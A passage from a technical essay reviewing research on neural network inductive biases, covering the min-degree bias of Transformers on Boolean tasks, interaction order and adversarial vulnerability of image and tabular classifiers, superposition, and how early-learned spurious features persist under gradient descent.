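No one has proved that Transformers have a min-degree preference. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) still describes the evidence for it as limited to experiments and much simpler architectures.

The original experiments used encoder-only Transformers, in which every position can attend to every other. On three tasks with 15 inputs, Abbe and colleagues measured coefficients close to those of the min-degree interpolator. In one task, the inputs form a circle and the label is the sum of all 15 products of three neighbours. Training omits inputs whose first three values are all −1. On those inputs, x₁x₂x₃ is −1, but the lower-degree expression that the min-degree interpolator uses in its place equals 7. The interpolator is therefore off by 8 on an eighth of all inputs, a squared error of 64 that averages to 8 over the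 full set, and the Transformer's mean squared error was 8.14.

They also trained a Transformer on the restricted voters, with 37 irrelevant inputs added. It learned the min-degree interpolator with a small leakage.

Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) repeated some of these tests with four-layer Transformers in *Making Transformers Logical*. When the target was the product of two inputs and the training set left out every example in which both were −1, the networks got 0% of the unseen inputs right. On the restricted voters, they averaged 60% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. The min-degree interpolator would score 0% on the first test and 50% on the second. Four runs at 50% and one at 100% would give almost exactly the mean and standard deviation reported for the voters, so one network probably learned the majority function itself.

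The 0% score is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures only whether the sign is right. The min-degree interpolator outputs −3 where the correct answer is +1, so its mean squared error over all inputs would be 4. The networks' error was 1.41. If the test inputs were spread evenly, the networks erred in the predicted direction, but their typical output on unseen inputs was about −1.4, roughly 40% of the way from −3 to the correct answer.

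### Where the bias weakens or fails

Leakage depends on the architecture. Abbe and colleagues found considerable leakage in ordinary networks with four hidden layers and in mean-field networks, which are wide two-layer networks scaled so that the first layer changes substantially during training. In the ordinary networks, larger learning rates increased leakage, but it stayed below one half at every rate that allowed stable training, so the low-degree solution still dominated.

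The bias can also disappear when the label depends on nearly all the inputs. A Transformer trained on a product of four inputs, one of them frozen, almost recovered the full product when there were no other inputs. Adding a few irrelevant inputs brought back the low-degree solution. In the circle task, the bias remains even though the label depends on every input, but the omitted examples involve only three of the 15 inputs.

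GPT-style language models use causal attention, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Abbe and colleagues tested this with products of two inputs out of 16. Here a leakage of 0 means the min-degree interpolator, and 1 means the true product:

| Inputs in the product | Frozen input | Leakage without position information | Leakage with position information |
|---|---|---|---|
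| First and second | First | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| First and second | Second | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 15th and 16th | 15th | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 15th and 16th | 16th | 0.47 | 0.01 |

Four other placements gave at most 0.15 without position information and 0.02 with it. So causal attention alone doesn't remove the bias, but it makes the result depend on where the inputs are, which would be strange if the bias were a general preference for simple functions.

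The clearest failure comes from inputs with more than two possible values. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, trained a Transformer to multiply x₁ and x₂, each of which could be −1, 0 or 1. In training, at least one of the two was always 1. The linear function x₁ + x₂ − 1 fits these data, but the network settled very close to

½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² − x₂² + x₁x₂ + x₁²x₂²).

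On these inputs, this formula equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂. When both are −1, it gives −1, while the linear function gives −3 and the true product is 1. The network therefore learned an interaction between the two inputs even though their separate effects were enough to fit the data. But "the smaller of the two" is a very short description, so the result is compatible with a preference for some other kind of simplicity.

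The bias doesn't always fail. When the label was always 1 and one input with five possible values was frozen, the Transformer learned the constant function and ignored the frozen input. Pushkin and colleagues prove that the bias holds in random features models for any real-valued inputs if the activation function is a suitable polynomial and the random weights are small enough.

### Correcting the bias

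The true function often has a symmetry that the min-degree interpolator lacks. Majority doesn't depend on the order of the votes, so a network that used this symmetry could infer the label for (−1, −1, +1) from (−1, +1, −1), which occurs in training. Majority also changes sign when every vote is reversed, so the label for (−1, −1, −1) is the opposite of the label for (+1, +1, +1). None of the four architectures that Abbe and colleagues trained on the restricted voters recovered the symmetric function.

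On the circle task, adding a penalty to the loss let the Transformer mostly recover the missing term, and its error fell from 8.14 to 0.95. The penalty is the squared difference between the network's output for a random input and its output for the same input with the positions shuffled. The method requires someone to know that the task has a symmetry, though apparently not exactly which one. Rotating the inputs in the circle task leaves the label unchanged, but most shuffles change it, so even the true function would incur some of the penalty as the paper describes it.

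Ma and colleagues changed the architecture instead. They added a mask to the attention layers that discourages chosen inputs from exchanging information, and the Transformers then got every unseen input right on both tasks. For majority, the mask keeps the voters from attending to one another, so the easy solution is to add up the votes and take the sign. The sum has no interactions, even though its sign is a function of degree 3. A function's degree therefore doesn't measure how hard it is for a particular architecture to compute.

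Random masks gave no consistent improvement, so the gain came from building in knowledge of the task. The researchers also tried setting the same attention pattern through the network's ordinary starting weights, but training soon overwrote it, and the score on unseen products stayed at 0%.

### Learning low degrees first and ending with them

*Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* argues that the network ends at a low-degree function because it learns low-degree terms first. But these are separate claims, and the proof for random features models does not use the order of learning. Small random weights make low-degree terms both easy to represent and quick to learn, so a network could learn those terms first and end at a low-degree function without the first causing the second.

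In the linear networks, timing does determine the result. Suppose the label is always 1 and one input is frozen at +1. The network outputs b + uvx, where x is the frozen input, b starts at 0, and u and v both start at a small value s. At every moment, the remaining error pushes b at full strength, but it pushes u only in proportion to v, and v only in proportion to u. By the time b has grown to B, u and v have each been multiplied by exp(B). Training stops when nothing is left to correct, which happens when

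b + s² × exp(2b) = 1.

| Starting value s | Final constant b | Final weight uv on the frozen input | Output when that input becomes −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.935 | 0.065 | 0.870 |
| 0.5 | 0.420 | 0.580 | −0.159 |

When the starting weights are small, the constant removes the error before the frozen input can gain much weight. With a starting value of 0.5, more than half of the output ends up depending on the frozen input.

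Early learning leads to a low-degree result here because the low-degree part can fit the data by itself and the alternative starts small. The first condition fails for the restricted voters, because no sum of separate effects fits all six kinds of vote. Errors therefore remain after the network has learned what each vote does alone, and either the pairs or the triple could remove them. By then the weights on all three voters may have grown, which would leave the triple at little disadvantage. This may partly explain why networks that change their first layer a lot show more leakage than random features models.

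Later data can also overturn an early low-degree solution. Abbe and colleagues trained a network on the product of 30 inputs, starting with examples that contained at most one −1, then at most two, and so on. At each stage, a low-degree function fit the examples so far but not those added at the next stage. The network learned the full product this way, but failed to learn it with ordinary training on as many as 100,000 examples.

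The effect of continuing to train on the same data is less clear. In the first Transformer experiments, training stopped once the loss was low, whereas Pushkin and colleagues kept training until the coefficients had settled. They suggest that the min-degree bias may be stronger with early stopping, but leave the question open. If they are right, some networks could reach the min-degree interpolator and then move away from it as training continues.

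A bias toward flat solutions, meaning ones whose loss changes little when the parameters do, could also favour low-degree functions, whatever the network learned first. Lintilhac and Shaikh study an idealised learner biased toward small parameters and flat solutions. For functions whose Fourier terms all have the same degree, they construct a Transformer whose sharpness, the opposite of flatness, grows at most in proportion to the number of terms times the cube of the degree. Their upper bound on the learner's error on new examples therefore rises with degree. In small Transformers trained on 8,192 examples, the gap between test and training loss also grew faster than linearly with degree. But an upper bound on the sharpness of one construction doesn't show that every high-degree solution is sharp.

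In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) study how much of a Transformer's parameter space each function occupies. They relate this to the function's sensitivity at each input, which is the number of single-bit changes to that input that would change the output. They prove that if a Transformer of fixed size must handle inputs of any length, functions with too few inputs of sensitivity zero have zero volume in parameter space, so a randomly initialized Transformer will almost surely not compute them.

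The theorem rules out the product of all the inputs, as a preference for low degree would suggest. It also rules out the function that copies the first bit, which has degree 1, because changing that bit always changes the output. The theorem allows majority, which has high-degree terms, because changing one bit changes its output only when the vote is close. Transformers learned majority reliably in the experiments. The theorem applies to inputs of unlimited length, so a Transformer may still easily learn to copy a bit from short inputs.

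## Interaction order and vulnerability to adversarial perturbations

A function's total influence is its average sensitivity over all possible inputs. It depends directly on Fourier degree, which is the simplest reason to suspect that high-order functions are easy to attack.

### The argument from influence

Suppose every input is a coin flip between +1 and −1. The influence of an input is the chance that flipping it changes the output, and total influence is the sum of these chances. For a function whose outputs are also +1 or −1, total influence equals

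sum over all sets S of |S| × (coefficient of S)².

Each term counts |S| times because flipping any one of its |S| inputs reverses its sign. The squared coefficients of such a function add up to 1, so its total influence is the average degree of its terms, weighted by their squared coefficients.

| Function | Calculation | Total influence | Chance that flipping one of three inputs at random changes the output |
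|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 × 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Majority of three | 3 × (1 × ¼) + 3 × ¼ | 1.5 | 1/2 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 × 1 | 3 | 1 |

Counting how often each vote decides the outcome gives the same total for majority. With three voters, each one decides the outcome when the other two disagree, which happens half the time, so the total is 3 × ½ = 1.5.

The connection doesn't carry over to Harsanyi interactions. With a baseline of 0, the AND of ten inputs is a single Harsanyi interaction of order 10. Flipping an input changes the output only if the other nine are all on, which has probability 1/512 for uniformly random inputs, so the total influence is 10/512, or about 0.02. The function is therefore very stable on average, but when all ten inputs are on, flipping any one of them changes the output.

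### What attacks change in image networks

The main evidence from real networks uses context order, the number of other patches left visible when researchers test whether two patches interact. Ren, Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary and attacked inputs in six image classifiers and a network that recognises three-dimensional objects. They made the attacked inputs with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves each input a small step in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back if it goes past a set limit. For images, the limit was 32/255 of the brightness range and each step was 2/255.

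In a normally trained ResNet-18, the average interaction with 95% of the other patches visible fell from 0.01 to −0.059 under attack. With fewer than half visible, it fell only a little. High context orders have little weight in a network's output, but they accounted for most of the attack's effect even after this weighting.

The researchers explain this result by noting that a larger context contains more of the perturbation, but this also makes the result harder to interpret. In an image of 100 patches, testing a pair of patches with five others visible exposes the network to 7% of the perturbed patches, while testing the pair with 95 others visible exposes it to 97%. High context orders also pick up interactions among only a few patches, so an attack that changed only three-patch interactions would have its largest measured effect at high orders and no effect when no other patches are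 visible. The result therefore suggests that attacks alter the joint effects of three or more patches, but it doesn't show that large groups of patches are the vulnerable ones. The researchers also measured interactions in log p, which may have made some patches appear to interact.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues then tried to undo attacks by weakening high-order interactions. They stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded, deleted a random share of the pixels, and filled each gap with the average of its surroundings. Deleting 30% of the pixels restored the correct answer for 44% of attacked images in ResNet-18 and 56% in DenseNet-161. Deleting one large square, a quarter of the image, restored only 7% and 11%. They prove that random deletion mainly weakens interactions of high context order, so they count these results as evidence that attacks work through such interactions. But random deletion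 also erases part of the perturbation and smooths what remains, and a small change can be enough to undo an attack that has only just succeeded.

The same study also examined adversarial training, a widely used defence in which a network trains on attacked inputs. In networks trained this way, low and middle context orders accounted for more of an attack's effect than in ordinary networks. To explain this, the researchers measured how consistently each pair of patches affects the output. They divided the absolute value of the pair's average interaction by the average absolute value of its interactions. This ratio is 1 if the pair pushes the output in the same direction in every context, and close to 0 if the pushes cancel out. Adversarially trained networks had higher ratios, especially at low context orders.

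The researchers conclude that these networks learn local patterns specific to one category, such as the head of a red-breasted merganser. An attacker who wants the network to classify the image as a bicycle must then construct the bicycle from pieces that all indicate a merganser. This is plausible, but a consistent pattern needn't be specific to one category. Blue water, for example, could consistently be evidence for every kind of water bird. The experiment also didn't vary consistency separately from adversarial training, so it can't show that consistency itself protects the network.

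### Networks trained to favour chosen orders

An experiment in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (December 2025) goes further by changing the context orders that networks use and then attacking them. It relies on two added losses, both based on a signal that compares the network's output at two levels of masking:

signal = average of [v(S₂) − (r₂/r₁) × v(S₁)],

where S₁ is a random subset of S₂, and the two sets contain fractions r₁ and r₂ of the inputs. The rescaling removes the effects of single inputs. If a network merely adds up its inputs' effects, showing eight inputs instead of four doubles the total on average, and subtracting twice the smaller total leaves only a constant. Anything else in the signal comes from interactions.

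The encouraging loss trains the network to classify correctly from this signal alone. The suppressing loss trains it to make the signal uninformative by rewarding equal probabilities for all classes. The researchers used these losses to make "low-order" networks that avoid high context orders, "mid-order" networks that favour contexts of 30% to 70% of the inputs, and "high-order" networks that avoid contexts of up to half the inputs.

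They attacked networks with five and eight layers on two tabular datasets. Census has twelve inputs describing a person, from which the network predicts income. Commercial has ten inputs describing a television broadcast, from which the network detects advertisements. The attack was again PGD, with a limit of 0.6 per input and 100 steps on Census, and a limit of 0.2 and 50 steps on Commercial. Each step was 0.01. The table gives the percentage of attacked inputs that each network classified correctly:

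| Network | Census, 5 layers | Census, 8 layers | Commercial, 5 layers | Commercial, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order | 42.40 | 44.65 | 29.76 | 28.86 |
| Normal | 38.22 | 39.33 | 27.01 | 25.92 |
| Mid-order | 15.93 | 18.10 | 23.70 | 22.55 |
| High-order | 7.31 | 2.02 | 22.00 | 20.58 |

The ranking is the same in all four columns, which is good evidence that the training losses affect robustness. The evidence that high orders make ordinary networks fragile is weaker. Suppressing high orders raised accuracy under attack by only three to five percentage points, and the low-order networks still got more than half of the attacked inputs wrong, so most of an ordinary network's fragility remained.

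The mid-order networks are also evidence against the idea that interactions at high context orders cause the fragility. Their interactions are strongest at middle orders, whereas ordinary networks have the U-shaped profile, with strong interactions at high orders. If the idea were right, mid-order networks should be more robust, but on Census they classified less than half as many attacked inputs correctly as ordinary networks did.

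Differences in accuracy without an attack could explain some of the smaller gaps. The paper describes the four types of network as having surprisingly close test accuracy, so these differences can't explain a drop from 38.22% to 7.31%. They could explain more of a three-point gap, since a network that gets more answers right before the attack can lose more of them. The low-order networks also fit their training data less closely, so ordinary networks with stronger regularization, or with training stopped at the same loss, would make a better comparison than fully trained ones.

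A limit on how much each pixel can change is meant to keep a picture looking the same to a person, but facts about a person have no comparable standard. A change of 0.6 in every input may describe someone whose income really is different. A good classifier should then change its answer, but this would count as a failure under the attack. Results from twelve inputs are also hard to extrapolate to the tens of thousands in a picture, where many tiny changes can add up.

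### What the added losses do to a network

The losses also act on interaction orders outside their intended range. Low-order networks are normally trained with a loss that suppresses interactions whose contexts contain at least 70% of the inputs. With ten inputs, the paper's formula for the weight of each context order in the loss signal puts only a fifth of the total weight on the intended orders, 7 and 8. Orders 4 and 5 each have more weight than either of them. Measurements on trained networks show that the interaction profile still shifts as intended, but some of the effect on robustness could come from the other orders.

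The loss for high-order networks has a more important side effect, because nothing in its signal cancels the effects of single inputs. Its range starts at zero, so S₁ is empty and the signal is the average output with half the inputs visible minus the output with none. To make this signal uninformative, the network's output must, on average, favor no class when half of the inputs are visible. All of the network's confidence must then come from the other half, so each input in that half has, on average, twice the effect it would have if the network added up its inputs evenly.

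A high-order network depends heavily on every input being right, much as an AND does. A low-order network is closer to an OR, in which a few inputs are enough and the rest add little. When all ten inputs are on, an attacker can change a ten-input AND by switching off one of them, but must switch off all ten to change a ten-input OR. The AND has only interactions of the highest context order, 8, and the OR has only those of the lowest, 0. Both functions depend on ten inputs and have the same total influence, but they differ in redundancy, meaning how well the output survives when some inputs change.

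Low context order therefore doesn't mean that a network uses small patterns. If two inputs interact when few other inputs are visible but not when all of them are, larger interactions must be cancelling the pair's interaction. The low-order networks may contain many of these larger interactions. If so, the experiment is evidence that redundancy protects networks from attack, but it provides little evidence about the number of inputs in a pattern.

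The evidence is more limited when order is defined as the number of input variables in an interaction. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* cites a proof that Bayesian neural networks, which use a distribution over parameters instead of fixed values, tend to avoid complex Harsanyi interactions, and connects this to their adversarial robustness. But Bayesian neural networks differ from ordinary ones in other ways that could also make them robust.

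Avoiding high context orders makes networks worse at recognising shapes. The bottleneck paper compared image networks on pictures with patches masked at random and pictures with only the edges masked, which leaves the object's layout intact. High-order networks did much better when the layout was intact. Low-order networks did about as well with random masking as with edge masking, and sometimes better, so they seem to have used little global structure. A maze agent trained like the low-order networks might resist small perturbations somewhat better but have more trouble telling a cross from a ring.

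### Fragility without interactions

Influence measures the effect of flipping inputs at random, whereas an attacker chooses which inputs to flip. In a majority vote among 10,001 people who each vote by coin toss, switching 50 votes at random changes the result about 5% of the time. An attacker who switches 50 votes from the winning side changes it about two thirds of the time, because the typical margin is about 100 votes and each switched vote reduces it by two.

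The same thing can happen without any interactions. Suppose a linear classifier has 10,000 inputs, gives each a weight of 0.01, adds them up and answers according to the sign of the total. If the inputs are independent with a variance of 1, the standard deviation of the total is

√(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1.

An attacker who moves every input by 0.01 in the same direction changes the total by

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.

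About two thirds of inputs have a total within 1 of zero, so the attacker can change the answer for those inputs by moving each number by a hundredth of its standard deviation. Random changes of the same size would typically move the total by only 0.01. The total contains only order-1 terms, so high-order interactions can't be necessary for adversarial vulnerability. Ren, Zhang and colleagues credit Goodfellow and colleagues with proposing that real networks are vulnerable because their features respond almost linearly.

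The attack works here because the classifier relies on many weak effects. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that a network can also be fragile because it relies on a single strong effect. In one of their datasets, each example has 50 coordinates, any one of which is enough to determine the label. The first coordinate is simple, with positive values belonging to one class and negative values to the other. The values of each of the other 49 fall into five regions that alternate between the classes.

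Trained networks relied entirely on the first coordinate, the simple feature. Shuffling its values among the examples reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling the values of all 49 others had no effect. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached perfect accuracy on them when the researchers removed the simple one.

This reliance makes attacks much easier. Suppose a change of size 1 is needed to make any one coordinate point to the wrong class. To fool a classifier that takes a majority vote of all 50 coordinates, an attacker must change about half of them, which takes a perturbation of Euclidean length √25 = 5, whereas a perturbation of length 1 is enough to fool a network that uses only the first coordinate.

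Shah and colleagues then searched for universal perturbations, single changes that each fool a network on many inputs. On this dataset, 99.6% of the perturbation fell on the simple coordinate. They also made pictures with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle, where either part was enough to identify the class almost perfectly. On these pictures, 99.3% of the perturbation fell on the digit.

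"Simple" here refers to the number of straight pieces a classifier needs to separate the classes, not to interaction order. In the original coordinates, every feature has order 1, but the experiments by default applied a random rotation, which mixes the coordinates before the network receives them. The simple feature is still a weighted sum of the inputs, so its order is still 1. Each complex feature has alternating regions along a weighted sum of many inputs, which creates interactions among those inputs. In the rotated data, networks therefore relied on the lowest-order feature, and also using the higher-order features would have made them harder to attack.

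The datasets are artificial, which limits how far the result generalizes. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, explain that such demonstrations use partly synthetic data because there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Still, the maze agent's training is similar, because two features both predict the reward. If the agent pursues red and ignores shape, an attacker only has to disguise the colour. An agent that required both features would fail just as easily, but one that accepted either as sufficient would be harder to mislead.

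Adversarial training made the networks somewhat more robust by getting them to combine several simple features, but they still ignored the complex ones. This fits the finding that adversarial training makes image networks rely on more consistent local patterns, though the two studies define simplicity differently.

### Non-robust features and high frequencies

Another explanation is that attacks use real evidence that people don't notice. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that images contain "non-robust features", patterns that help to predict the label but that tiny changes can alter. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) describes the key experiment. Researchers perturbed images so that a network assigned them to a wrong class, then trained a network on these images with the wrong labels. The trained network classified ordinary images correctly,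 so the perturbations must have contained useful information about the classes.

Non-robust features can have any order, since a network might detect a faint texture either by adding up pixels or by comparing them. The experiment therefore explains why networks learn features that attackers can use, but it doesn't imply that those features involve many inputs.

Other researchers attribute attacks to high spatial frequencies. Ren, Zhang and colleagues found that interactions at high context orders distinguished attacked images from ordinary ones better than frequencies did. This comparison is biased towards interactions, because they are calculated from the network's output, which the attack was designed to change, whereas frequencies depend only on the image. A fairer test would compare how strongly the network responds to each frequency with how strongly it responds at each context order.

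### Superposition

More recent work attributes fragility to how networks store features. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if each feature is a direction and the directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. This works because only a few features are active in a normal input, but when a later layer reads one feature, it also picks up a small amount of interference from every other active feature that overlaps with it.

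An attacker can combine these contributions. If 100 features each overlap with a target by 0.05, activating each by 0.1 shifts the target by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. The contributions add up as they do in the linear classifier, but inside the network.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea in networks whose class scores contained no interactions. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the correct label was the class with the most evidence. The networks had two linear layers with fewer dimensions between them than there were classes, so the classes had to share directions. The networks were over 95% accurate, but the researchers could alter inputs to change the networks' answers without changing which class had the most evidence.

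They also calculated the best attack from the directions the network had learned. To move an input from class j to class k, each piece of evidence should change in proportion to how well its direction matches the difference between the two classes' directions. Attacks found by PGD closely matched this prediction. The cosine similarity between the predicted and actual attacks (1 means the same direction) was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random perturbations had a similarity of zero. Training can therefore produce a network like the linear counterexample, whose scores are purely order 1 but which is still vulnerable.

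Stevinson and colleagues also found the predicted structure in attacks on vision transformers, which are highly nonlinear. They present superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of vulnerability.

Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to reconstruct 100 features from 20 hidden units, and varied superposition directly by changing how often each feature was active. When features were rarer, the networks packed more of them into the same space and generally became easier to attack. One exception was that vulnerability dropped when features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but the resulting networks were often more robust than expected from the superposition that remained. The geometry of the overlaps therefore seems to matter as well as their number.

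The evidence for full-sized networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18, which are trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few features at a time. More robust versions of the network were easier to reconstruct, as expected if they contain less superposition. But adversarial training changes many things besides superposition, and the researchers had no way to reduce superposition alone in a network of this size.

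Superposition could also explain why attacks seem to affect high context orders. Networks can learn thresholds that block small amounts of interference. If an attack adds a little interference from each of many patches, the interference from a few patches is blocked, but the total from most of them exceeds the threshold. The masking test would then find a large effect only when much of the image is visible, even if each patch contributed separately before the threshold. None of these studies measured interaction order and superposition in the same networks. If reducing superposition removed the changes at high context orders, those changes would be a result of interference, and order would not be a separate cause of fragility.

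## Whether features learned early keep their influence

Premise 3 of the argument about goals is that what a network learns first keeps its influence. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, networks relied on a single simple feature and ignored 49 complex ones. The simple feature was right on every training example, so relying on it caused no errors for training to correct. A harder test of the premise uses a simple feature that is sometimes wrong, so that training penalizes relying on it.

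A feature learned early can keep its influence in two senses. It may continue to control the network's answers, or it may only remain in the network's representation, the internal activity that the last layer turns into an answer. If an agent can still detect redness but no longer pursues it, redness has kept its influence only in the second sense.

### Two features that usually agree

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) builds such a test from functions whose inputs are each +1 or −1. One group of inputs determines the core feature, which always equals the label. A separate group determines the spurious feature, which equals the label on a share λ of the examples. The remaining inputs are irrelevant. This design lets researchers set the Fourier degree of each feature and the correlation between them independently, which is hard to do with photographs.

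The main experiments used a two-layer network with 100 neurons, trained by SGD on a constant supply of new examples. In one experiment, the spurious feature was a product of four inputs and the core feature was a product of ten. In another, the spurious feature was a staircase of degree 7 and the core feature was a staircase of degree 14, each thresholded at zero to give a yes-or-no answer. λ was 0.9 in both experiments.

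The researchers tested which feature controlled the network's answers by using inputs where the two features agree only half the time. They measured the correlation between the answers and each feature, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. They then tested what the network represented by freezing every layer except the last, retraining that layer to report one of the features, and measuring the correlation again. They call this second measurement the decoded correlation.

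The network first learned the product of four inputs and based its answers on it, as the leap calculation predicts. It later learned the product of ten inputs, and its answers changed. The network took longer to learn the core feature when the spurious feature was simpler or the correlation was stronger. The correlation strength, λ, made little difference until it reached about 0.8, after which the delay grew steeply. Even a spurious feature nearly as complex as the core one caused a substantial delay.

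But the delay was temporary, and even at λ = 0.99 the network learned the core feature perfectly. With enough training, one counterexample in a hundred stopped the feature learned first from determining the network's answers.

In the staircase experiment, the network learned the two features at overlapping times. Both staircases start with a single input, so both have a strong gradient from the beginning. The difference between degree 7 and degree 14 matters only later. This overlap is a problem for methods such as Just Train Twice, which trains a network briefly, treats its mistakes as the likely counterexamples, and trains again with more weight on them. On a harder pair of staircases, Qiu and colleagues compared the examples these methods selected with the true counterexamples. Fewer than half of the examples in the two sets combined ever appeared in both.

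### How one feature slows another

The delay follows from how gradient descent uses errors. Suppose the spurious feature is right on 90 of 100 examples. A network that knows only this feature does best by giving its answer a probability of 90%. That leaves an error of 0.1 on each of the 90 examples and 0.9 on each of the other ten. The core feature is right on all 100, so its gradient is proportional to

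90 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9 = 18.

Without the spurious feature, every answer would still have a probability of 50%, and the sum would be 100 × 0.5 = 50. The core gradient is therefore 36% of what it would otherwise be. Qiu and colleagues derive the general factor, 4λ(1 − λ):

| λ | Counterexamples per 100 | Core gradient, relative to no correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 0.64 |
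| 0.9 | 10 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

This fits the steep rise in the delay above λ = 0.8. At λ = 0.99, the core gradient is small but not zero, and half of it comes from the single counterexample. At λ = 1, there are no counterexamples, so the network can reduce its error towards zero with the spurious feature alone. The core gradient then shrinks as the network's predictions become more confident.

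This effect is called gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) extended it to features that differ in strength.

A two-feature example shows what strength does when both features are always right. Let s₁ be the strength of colour in the input and s₂ the strength of shape, and let the network's output in favour of the correct label be

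z = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂,

where both weights start at zero. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the error on each example is 1/(1 + eᶻ). Each training step raises w₁ in proportion to s₁ times this error and w₂ in proportion to s₂ times the same error. The contributions of colour and shape to the output therefore stay in the ratio s₁² to s₂².

If colour is three times as strong as shape, it supplies nine tenths of the output, however long training continues. By the time the output z reaches 5, the error has fallen from 0.5 to 0.007, and shape has contributed only 0.5. With equal strengths, shape would have contributed 2.5. When the features conflict, as in a red ring, colour's 4.5 outweighs shape's 0.5, so the network classifies by colour.

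Pezeshki and colleagues prove a version of this for two partly overlapping features in a linearized network, one so wide that its internal features hardly change during training. They also trained an ordinary two-layer network to separate two curved clusters of points in a plane. The network used both coordinates when no straight line could separate the clusters, but only the horizontal one when they moved the points just far enough apart for a straight line to work. Training longer, penalizing large weights, and switching from SGD to Adam all failed to make it use the vertical coordinate too.

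In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) train both layers together instead of using a linearized network. Their core feature is the exclusive-or of two inputs, and their spurious feature is a third input. They prove that if counterexamples become rare enough as the number of inputs grows, the network ends up right on almost every example where the features agree and wrong on almost every counterexample, even after enough training to learn exclusive-or by itself. The theorem doesn't establish whether the network would learn exclusive-or with more training.

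In one of their simulations, with 100 inputs and counterexamples making up a tenth of the data, the spurious feature dominated throughout. When counterexamples were more common, some neurons picked up exclusive-or after about 500 steps. For an idealized single neuron that has already fitted the spurious feature, they calculate that the core feature grows exponentially at a rate of

2m(1 − m) × log((1 − m)/m),

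where m is the share of counterexamples. The rate is 0.40 when m is 0.1, 0.09 when m is 0.01 and 0.014 when m is 0.001. In this model, the network learns the core feature eventually as long as there are any counterexamples, but the wait grows without limit as they disappear. An experiment at λ = 0.99 therefore tells us little about what happens at λ = 1, and a real training run may end before even a λ slightly below 1 makes a difference.

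### What remains of the early feature

Qiu and colleagues' network still represented the spurious feature after it had learned the core one. At high λ, the decoded correlation with the spurious feature stayed high through much more training, even when the researchers penalized large weights. At λ of about 0.6, the correlation declined as the network learned the core feature.

Separate groups of neurons learned the two features. Neurons that had learned the spurious feature kept their large weights on its inputs, while neurons that had not taken part in this early learning later learned the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar found the same division in their simulations, and Qiu and colleagues observed it in a four-layer network.

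Their evidence for such a division in image networks is weaker. They retrained the last layer of a network on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which water birds usually appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. The network used 135 neurons to recognize the bird and 72 to recognize the background, with six in both groups. But it had 1,622 active neurons, and two random groups of those sizes would share six on average, so the small overlap is not evidence that training separates the features.

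The loss itself partly explains why the spurious feature persists. Suppose the network's output is the sum of a core part of size c and a spurious part of size s. When the features agree, the output in favour of the correct label is c + s, and on counterexamples it is c − s. The spurious part makes the network more confident on 90% of examples and less confident on 10%. With c = 0, the best value of s is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Qiu and colleagues say that it falls to zero as c grows, but their formula for the loss implies that it falls only to half its original value. When c is large, the loss is nearly proportional to

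0.9 × e⁻ˢ + 0.1 × eˢ,

which is lowest at s = 1.1. At λ = 0.6, the same calculation gives 0.2, which fits the fading they observed.

Even a network that learned the core feature first would reduce its loss a little by adding the spurious one. The spurious feature's persistence at high λ therefore isn't clear evidence that it lasts because it was learned early.

Persistence also depends on the optimizer. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so a parameter with a small gradient moves about as far per step as one with a large gradient. This should reduce the head start of simple features. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared Adam and SGD on Boolean data of the kind that Qiu and colleagues designed. The spurious feature was a single input, the core feature was a staircase of degree 8, and λ was 0.9. At similar training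 loss, they found:

| Optimizer | Test accuracy | Decoded core correlation | Decoded spurious correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 89.58% | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Adam | 97.87% | 0.87 | 0.36 |

Adam weakened the spurious feature in the representation without eliminating it. Adam made no difference in the experiment with points in a plane, perhaps because the separated clusters, unlike the Boolean data, contained no counterexamples.

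Individual neurons can also change their role. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) tracked neurons in a ResNet-18 trained on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colours usually match their class. After about the tenth iteration, nearly all neurons that responded mainly to the digit's class continued to do so, but those that responded mainly to colour were less stable. In a simpler network with a high learning rate, large updates "reset" the growing reliance on colour. The researchers presume that mistakes on counterexamples caused these updates. If so, a network trained without counterexamples would have no such resets.

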